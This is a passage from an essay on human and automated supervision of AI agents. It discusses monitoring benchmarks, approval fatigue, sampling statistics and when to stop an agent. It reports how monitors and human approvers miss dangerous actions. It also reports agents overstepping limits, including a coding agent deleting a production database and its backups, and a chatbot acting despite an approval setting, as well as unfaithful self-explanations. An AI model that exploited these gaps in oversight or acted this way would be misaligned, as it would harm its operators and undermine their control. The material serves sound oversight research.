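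A monitor can also exploit patterns in the labels without understanding the runs. The paper on ReplayRCA, a newer benchmark, reports that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. It takes this range from Naagarajan and Streif, whose own claim is narrower. Their three results (67%, 88% and 96%) all use labels they wrote themselves for τ-bench runs, mostly runs in which the agent gave up. On Who&When, the best rule based only on position was right 12% to 16% of the time.

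The pattern arises because few failures have a decisive step, after which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Naagarajan and Streif found such a step in only 66 of the 596 failures. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Among the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

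A monitor that does not know a labelling convention will look incompetent. On one set of airline runs, Mistral-24B identified the step labelled as decisive 41% of the time. This rose to 85% after the researchers explained that giving up counted as the decisive step. Most of its earlier errors on those runs were disagreements about what the question meant.

### Replaying the run

The language model in *DeFA* has to imagine whether a correct action at the suspected step would have saved the run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, make the change and let the agent carry on. Their preprint describes a simulated back office for an online shop, where small AI agents refund customers, cancel orders and adjust stock. Another model, the diagnoser, reads a run and learns that it failed, but not why. It has to name one step and one replacement action. The software then tests the diagnosis:

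1. It repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step $t$ and checks that every observation comes out exactly as before.
2. It carries out the replacement action $a'$ and lets the same agent finish the task alone. It does this five times.
3. It does the same five times with the agent's original action $a_t$, as a placebo.
4. It subtracts the second success rate from the first.

If $m$ of the five continuations succeed with the replacement action and $m_0$ of the five succeed with the original one, the score is

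$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{m - m_0}{5}$$

Canale and Soulis call this causal repair and report it in percentage points. The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover unaided. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, so a diagnoser with no insight could have been credited with repairing those runs.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Three of the diagnoses had very different effects:

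| Step chosen | Replacement action | Successes | Placebo successes | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Acting on the last diagnosis changed a correct refund, which caused failures in runs that would otherwise often have succeeded. A benchmark that accepted only step 43 would have marked the second diagnosis wrong too, even though looking up the order at step 34 usually led the run to succeed.

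The full test used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. Of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores do not reliably rank the models. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, possibly because some runs contained several separate mistakes and the rules allowed only one correction.

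OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last, so naming the last step does not work as a shortcut here.

Causal repair measures whether a correction works, not whether the diagnoser found the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnoser can rescue the run by correcting either step. Canale and Soulis accept this because an operator mainly wants the correction to work. Step 5 is the more useful answer for someone trying to learn why the agent skips policies.

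### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could either let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. The supervisor did not know how the run would end, and the researchers mixed 25 runs that were going to succeed with the 62 failures.

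The supervisors were good at distinguishing failing runs from good ones. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, and four of the five intervened in no more than three of the 25 good ones. The tasks came with company policies and order records, so a supervisor could often check a pending refund against a written rule. A written rule is a much better standard than Mistral-24B's unaided opinion, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so the better standard may not explain the whole difference in results.

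Intervening in a failing run did not ensure that it succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failures but raised the success rate by only 30.6 points, the smallest gain among the five supervisors. When it diagnosed the same runs after the fact, the gain was 45.2 points. The difference was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 23 points. The other three models that took both roles showed no detectable difference between them.

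The timing of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions may explain this weakness. It tended to step in early, and in 81% of the failing runs it made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy. The agent still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake. The other supervisors more often corrected the pending action. This finding comes from only one model, so it is unclear whether other strong diagnosers share the weakness.

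Replay gives Canale and Soulis a firmer standard than a label, but it requires an environment that software can restore exactly and a program that can specify the correct final state. Most real work lacks both. Nobody can unsend an email to a real customer, and a database is hard to rewind once other people have changed it. In the simulated shop, the program that generates each task also supplies the expected refunds and emails. So replay can show which models are good at diagnosis in a test environment, but not whether a live run on a new task was correct. The results come from a single simulation, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

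### Pointing a person to the evidence

A monitor could instead find the decisions that matter and let the user judge them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a software engineering benchmark for this task. It has three subsets of 100 examples each, which differ in what the monitor can use as a reference.

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete a few requirements from a task document but leave the program that implements them unchanged. The monitor has to notice choices in the program that the document no longer settles, and write questions for the user.
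- In SilentSwap, the document stays complete, but the researchers make five changes to the program that contradict it. The program's existing tests still pass.
- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents in which the programmer later objected to something. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to name the decision that the user should check.

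A silent change could occur in a program that marks answers. According to the document, an answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly, but the changed program also accepts answers with a similar meaning. If 60 of 100 answers match exactly and another 15 mean the same in different words, the reported score rises from 60% to 75%. The tests include no reworded answers, so they still pass. Someone comparing this score with an older one would mistake the change in marking for an improvement in the answers.

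To help the monitor find such things, Sun and colleagues organise the material into an evidence graph. A program builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model. It cuts code or a trace into small pieces, records where each came from, and groups the pieces into behaviours. A behaviour in code consists of a condition, an operation and a result, and one in a trace consists of a demand, an action and a response. The program then groups behaviours that belong to the same function or task, and links groups where one calls or refers to another. In the marking example, the monitor would see the rule for accepting answers, with its line numbers, beside the passage in the document that requires an exact match.

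The researchers compared eight models with and without the graph. Four of their nine metrics show the pattern, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- SpecGAP's semantic F1 measures how well the monitor's findings match the deleted requirements. An AI judge gives each match 1, 0.5 or 0. Dividing the total by the number of findings gives the precision $P$, dividing it by the number of deleted requirements gives the recall $R$, and the score is $2PR/(P+R)$. With five deleted requirements and four findings worth 2.5 in all, $P$ is 0.625, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.56.
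- SilentSwap's localization score measures how closely the lines of code that the monitor names overlap the changed ones, averaged over the five changes. The monitor gets nothing for a change if it names the wrong file or function.
- FeedbackTrace's verification point alignment is 1 if an AI judge finds that the monitor named the same decision as the reference answer, with the same consequences, 0.5 if it did so partly and 0 otherwise.
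- FeedbackTrace's evidence hit rate is the share of examples in which the monitor cited at least one of the pieces of evidence in the reference answer.

| Metric | GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna with graph | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic F1 | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| Localization score | 0.403 | 0.455 | 0.555 | 0.681 |
| Verification point alignment | 0.460 | 0.485 | 0.420 | 0.505 |
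| Evidence hit rate | 0.530 | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The graph helped in most comparisons, but the scores remain modest. Every example in these tests contained something worth reporting, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test in which half the examples did not. On FeedbackTrace, Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the examples it should have and 84% of those it should not have. OpenAI scores its monitors by multiplying the share of examples correctly flagged by the share correctly left alone. By that measure Luna scores 0.15, below the 0.25 expected from flipping a coin. Kimi K3 caught 58% and wrongly flagged 30%, for a score of 0.41.

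Monitors often failed even when they had the evidence they needed. The researchers traced the failures of three models that used the graph. In every FeedbackTrace failure, the monitor already had the relevant evidence, but it either drew the wrong conclusion from the right passage or focused on a different decision.

Part of the regress reappears in the scoring, because two AI judges awarded the marks for meaning. They gave Kimi K3 with the graph 0.550 and 0.460 for verification point alignment. The graph improved that model's score under both judges, so the comparison with and without the graph is more reliable than the absolute scores. The localization score and evidence hit rate use fixed rules. People reviewed the reference answers, and on FeedbackTrace two reviewers agreed in 93 of 100 cases. But the benchmark includes only decisions to which a user objected, so an agent's mistake could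 not become a reference answer if the user never noticed it.

### How far evidence gets around the regress

When an alarm comes with good evidence, the monitor's reliability can be almost irrelevant, because the user can check the evidence directly, as with the certificate attached to a production plan. Suppose the monitor reports that the marking program accepts similar answers although the document requires exact ones. The user can read both passages in a minute and see whether they conflict or the monitor has misread them. If they conflict, the finding is correct however often the monitor is wrong elsewhere.

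Another AI system can do the monitoring only if the evidence it provides is sound and the user can judge it. A monitor that quotes the agent's own summary adds nothing to what the agent claimed. FeedbackTrace therefore required its reference answers to include a successful tool result for every claim that the agent had completed an action. Even these results can mislead. In one case, a tool reported success after failing to change any code. The user also needs their own standard for judging the evidence. A programmer knows whether they wanted to keep the saved data, but may not know whether an unfamiliar statistical method suits the problem.

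Sun and colleagues also did not measure whether people make better decisions when they can see the evidence. They tested their system on five research tasks, running a coding agent once with it and once without. In one case, the agent with the system found that some added training data came from the data used to measure accuracy, so an apparent gain of 3.3 percentage points could not be trusted. These are useful illustrations, but the system also prompted the agent to review its work and gave it checklists, so the graph may not be what helped.

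When the monitor raises no alarm, the user has nothing to check. Kimi K3 with the graph cited none of the reference evidence in 39 of the 100 FeedbackTrace examples, and the user could not tell from its report which 39. To estimate how much a monitor misses, a person has to read some of the runs it passed. If they read 100 chosen at random and find no mistakes, up to about 3% of the passed runs could still be bad, at 95% confidence. This assumes the person would have recognised a bad run.

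## What can a person still judge at the meta-level?

Someone who reads 100 runs out of several thousand is judging the system as a whole instead of checking every decision. Bainbridge thought people could do only this when a computer decides faster than they can, but she said little about what it involves. Meta-level supervision can be divided into six tasks, none of which requires the person to follow how the system reached each decision.

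| Task | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Set goals and limits | What the system should achieve and what it must never do |
| Approve a plan | Whether the proposed steps would achieve the goal |
| Judge the outcome | Whether the result is what people wanted |
| Sample runs | Whether a few runs, read closely, were acceptable |
| Track reliability | Whether the system fails too often, or more often than it used to |
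| Stop the system | Whether the likely damage outweighs the cost of stopping |

A person who sets goals and limits is creating a referent. The other five tasks all need one that already exists.

### Supervisory control

Engineers were already studying a similar division of labour when Bainbridge wrote. Sheridan and Verplank discussed it for remotely operated undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), and called it supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, chaired a two-day workshop on the subject in February 1983, five months after Bainbridge first presented her paper.

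*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports a workshop's conclusions on supervisory control, in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, receives information from it and adjusts it from time to time. The computer controls the process through its own sensors and equipment. In a reactor, for example, the operator might enter a target of 90 °C, and the computer would read the thermometer and move the cooling valve many times a minute.

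Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A supervisor who monitors and diagnoses may need to know why the computer did something, so supervisory control is broader than what Bainbridge thought possible for fast, fully specified decisions. Meta-level supervision is the part of the job that a supervisor can still do when there isn't time to find out why.

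The workshop concluded that such a system still needs a person, because someone has to be able to set new subgoals, and that it is vulnerable to errors in human decisions. People working at the meta-level make fewer decisions, but a badly chosen goal affects everything the computer does afterwards.

Sheridan and Hennessy compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. Friedrichsen's blog post about AI agents, *AI and the ironies of automation*, goes further and describes supervising them as a leadership role. The supervisor sets the direction and is responsible for the result, but controls the work only by giving instructions. Friedrichsen points out that companies usually train people before putting them in charge of a team, but says he has never seen anyone trained this way before taking charge of a group of agents.

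### How developers supervise their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used coding agents at work. They asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, and identified four forms of oversight.

The first, a priori control, happens before the developer assigns a task. Developers wrote standing instructions about the project, chose how freely the agent could act and listed things it must never delete. Some put a lot of work into this, while others kept the default settings.

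In co-planning, the developer and the agent drafted a plan together. Developers questioned the agent's choices and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. They also divided large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. One developer explained that they knew what a small function would receive and what it should return.

Dividing a task in this way gives the checker some standard to judge against. A developer can say what a function that converts dates should return, even though nobody can say in advance what the thirtieth action of a long run should be. The pieces may still not fit together. The same developer had seen agents settle an important technical question in one part of a project, forget about it and settle it differently hours later.

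Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. The developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about post hoc review, checking the work after the agent has finished. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction also had to be reviewed, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault.

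To keep this work manageable, the developers used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a faithful account of the work | The agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
| Treat code that passes its tests as correct | The tests leave out something the user needs |
| Skim the code, explanations and summaries | The error looks like everything around it |
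| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer has no standard of their own to apply |

People who use the last shortcut check least in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. That added confidence is justified only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

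Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Their sample was narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. The researchers suspect that so few watched in real time because small tasks finish quickly and their results are fairly easy to review. People have more reason to watch a run that lasts for hours, but it is also harder to follow.

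### What approvals and interruptions reveal

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people than the interviews, but its data on experience come from only one coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could also choose to have all actions approved automatically, and they could interrupt the agent during a turn, meaning the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

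| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users move towards meta-level supervision as they gain experience. But users who approve every action in advance can object during a turn only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users became no more watchful. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

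Many interruptions are not meant to catch errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations by hand. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

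People object much more often after a turn than during it. In the Claude Code sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. This fits the interviews, in which developers said they mainly reviewed finished work. Many objections therefore come after the agent has acted, which is acceptable if it has drafted some code but not if it has deleted a database.

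People are bad at approving actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would reject a dangerous one. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

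The fall during a session suggests inattention more than not knowing what correct behaviour looks like, since the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify changing its product so that an automatic classifier now reviews actions by default. The study is still one of the largest direct tests of whether people notice a dangerous action in time to prevent it.

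Users treat plans differently, and reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. That is more scrutiny than one might expect given Friedrichsen's description of confidently worded plans of 50 to several hundred lines, with the one mistake somewhere around line 123. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans they approve.

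Users may also be mistaken about which decisions will reach them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes went ahead with an action, such as creating an email draft, after an automatic review that the user was not told about. Bainbridge, citing Enstrom and Rouse, wrote that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same problems as a team that has not agreed who is responsible for what.

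### How much a sample can show

Sampling avoids the long stream of requests, because the reviewer can choose when to read and how many runs to take. Suppose a share $p$ of all runs is bad and the reviewer recognises a share $r$ of the bad runs they read. The probability of catching at least one bad run in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - pr)^n$$

If 1% of runs are bad and the reviewer reads 100, a perfect reviewer has a 63% chance of catching at least one bad run. A reviewer who recognises half of the bad runs has a 39% chance. Half is realistic for some tasks, since the people who judged Magentic-UI's answers caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones.

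| Bad runs recognised | Chance of catching one in 100 runs | Runs to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | about 300 |
| Half | 39% | about 600 |
| 13.6% | 13% | about 2,200 |

The last row uses the rate from the experiment with dangerous commands. This is a pessimistic case, because a reviewer reading a run should do better than someone clicking through requests. Reading the three samples at five minutes a run would take about 25, 50 and 183 hours.

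A sample with no detected mistakes is also less reassuring when the reviewer can miss them. After 100 runs with no mistakes found, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad runs is about 3% for a perfect reviewer, 6% for one who recognises half of the bad runs and 22% for one who recognises 13.6% of them.

These figures rest on the assumption that recognition is a matter of chance, so a reviewer who misses an error today might catch the same error tomorrow. But reviewers often miss a whole class of errors. Someone who doesn't know that Washington residents pay less at the aquarium will accept the wrong ticket price every time, and reading ten times as many runs will not help.

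Tracking reliability is harder than catching a single bad run, because the supervisor has to estimate a rate. Suppose an update doubles the share of bad runs from 1% to 2%. A reviewer who reads 100 runs after the update and recognises half of the bad ones has a 37% chance of finding none.

Reviewers make the opposite mistake too and reject good runs. If they wrongly reject a share $f$ of the good runs, the share they reject overall is

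$$q = pr + (1-p)f$$

With $p$ at 1%, $r$ at 50% and $f$ at 2%, they reject about 2.5% of runs, and four out of five of those are good. A supervisor who knows $r$ and $f$ can work back to the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

The estimated share of bad runs is very sensitive to $f$. If the supervisor believes that reviewers wrongly reject 2.4% of good runs instead of 2%, the estimate falls from 1% to less than 0.2%.

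People turn to sampling because they cannot tell whether each run is correct. But to interpret the sample, they need to know how well their reviewers can tell, and measuring $r$ and $f$ requires a set of runs already known to be good or bad. Planted errors can partly meet this need, but only for the kinds of error that someone has thought of planting.

An automatic monitor can help a supervisor find bad runs by narrowing down which ones to read. In a set of 1,000 runs, 10 of them bad, the activation monitor that Naagarajan and Streif tested would flag about 6 bad runs and 99 good ones. A supervisor who reads all 105 and has a 50% chance of recognising each bad run has a 98% chance of catching at least one. But the flagged runs aren't typical, and they leave out about 4 of the bad ones, so the supervisor still needs a random sample to estimate how often the system fails.

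### Whose decision should people accept?

Bainbridge asked whose decision should prevail when the computer's decision looks wrong to the supervisor, given that the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. The answer depends on how often the supervisor and the computer are each right, and on how serious their mistakes are.

Suppose a computer and a person each choose between two options, such as opening a valve or leaving it closed. The computer is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent.

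| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 76% | 19% |
| Computer wrong | 4% | 1% |

The person and the computer disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the computer is right in 19 of those (about 83%). If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the person should always defer to the computer, so there is no reason to ask for their opinion.

But mistakes rarely cost the same. Let $L$ be the damage from a wrong action and $c$ the cost of stopping a correct one. When the two disagree, stopping is worthwhile if

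$$0.04\,L > 0.19\,c \qquad\text{or}\qquad L > 4.75\,c$$

The operator's objection raises the probability that the computer is wrong from 5% to 17%. If a needless stop costs \$1,000, an operator who objects should therefore stop the computer whenever a wrong action would cost more than \$4,750, even though the objection is probably mistaken. This makes Bainbridge's dilemma less severe than it looks, because a person can be a worse judge than the computer and still be a useful check on it.

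The figure of 4.75 is unreliable, however, because it combines two kinds of disagreement that can be very different. Suppose that opening the valve is right in 99 cases out of 100 and that both error rates are the same whichever option is right. When the computer chooses to open the valve and the person objects, the computer is right 99.8% of the time, and stopping is worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least 470 times as much harm as a needless stop. When the computer chooses to leave the valve closed and the person objects, the person is right about 95% of the time. A supervisor who knew only that the computer is right in 83% of disagreements overall would defer to it in both cases.

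It is also doubtful that the person and the computer err independently, because the same confusing reading can mislead both. If the person also errs in half of the cases where the computer does, but is still right 80% of the time overall, the computer is right in 87.5% of disagreements and the threshold rises to 7.

Average accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. If the computer is right only 60% of the time in unusual conditions and the operator 75%, the operator would be right in two thirds of their disagreements. To benefit from this, the operator has to recognise that conditions are unusual, which requires knowing what is normal.

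Someone also has to work out the 95% and the 80% by scoring past decisions against correct ones. With more than two options, the two can disagree and both be wrong, so siding with either may still produce a mistake.

Anthropic's experiment provides some real disagreements. On the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The outcome depends heavily on how an organisation combines the two verdicts:

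| Rule | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| The person has the final say | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier has the final say | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one can block | 943 (89.6%) |

Letting either the classifier or the person block a command catches the most unsafe commands, but the person adds only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. If their mistakes were independent, the testers would have caught about 16, so their errors seem to overlap. The experiment has no figures for safe commands that the classifier blocks, where a person's judgement might be more useful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, given the damage such mistakes can do, if those reviewers are much more attentive than the testers were.

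*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' $g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

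Bainbridge's operator is in the second position. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had AI agents to supervise, so they are mainly of historical interest. The later test with dangerous commands agrees with them in one respect, since a person with the final say would have undone most of the classifier's benefit. The pooled results concern overall performance and do not settle whether an operator should be able to stop a system, because preventing a few disasters can justify many needless stops.

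People may also overrule a computer at the wrong moments, when they have the least time to think. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let the computer assign most tasks when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy.

### Stopping in time

A person who correctly decides to stop a process must also do so in time. Bainbridge sorted failures by how long people have to react. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If there is less time, well-practised responses can help the operator gain some, but they require frequent practice on an accurate simulator. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. She concluded that people should not build the process at all if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure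 are unacceptable.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent running in the software Cursor that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Nobody could have read the agent's reasoning, recognised the danger and stopped it in that time. A limit set beforehand, such as denying the agent access to the backups, would have protected them without anyone watching.

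Some products also make it hard to stop an agent mid-run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. With 5 of them, users can't easily intervene between sending a request and the agent finishing. Another 6, sold to businesses, often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and no person is involved while they carry out the task. For these agents, meta-level supervision happens mostly before and after a run.

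### A computer that people can follow

Bainbridge instead proposed a computer that works in a way and at a pace that operators can follow. They could then object to a single step rather than having to accept or reject the whole decision.

In the plant that makes two products, a rule that anyone can follow earns \$100 less than the best plan. The best plan, 20 tonnes of each product, earns \$1,000. The rule is to make as much as possible of the product that earns more per tonne, which uses up all the raw material on 30 tonnes of the first product and earns \$900. The plant can avoid this loss because a short certificate proves that the \$1,000 plan is the best one. Giving up earnings for a decision people can follow makes sense only where no such check exists.

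A simpler method may also make more mistakes. Suppose a computer using a method that nobody can follow makes 5 errors in 100 decisions, and the operator catches one, leaving 4. With a method that people can follow, it makes 8 errors. Fewer than 4 of these remain only if the operator catches more than half. Experiments would have to show whether operators would catch that many. Ephrath found that checking a computer aid added to operators' workload, which is a reason for caution.

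The time required can be an even bigger problem. If an agent takes 200 steps at 5 seconds each, it finishes in about 17 minutes. A person who needs 30 seconds to understand each step would stretch the run to 100 minutes and have no time for anything else. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had given up watching and criticising every step because it was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

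A compromise is to slow down only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 steps would contain one or two, and a person could spend ten minutes on each and still keep most of the time saved. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and the rate will be much higher for some kinds of work. The person would also need to know how the agent arrived at the action. For example, an email offering a refund of €12.26 looks fine to someone who hasn't worked out from the order that the customer is owed €2.66.

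Bainbridge could assume that her computer's steps were the basis of its decisions, because someone had written the rules it followed. An operator who traced those steps would find the cause of a disagreement. An AI agent can be made to work slowly and explain every step in plain language, but its explanation may leave out what influenced the decision. One of the developers estimated that the agent's stated reasons were wrong about 10% of the time, and said it was so confident that "you don't get to know".
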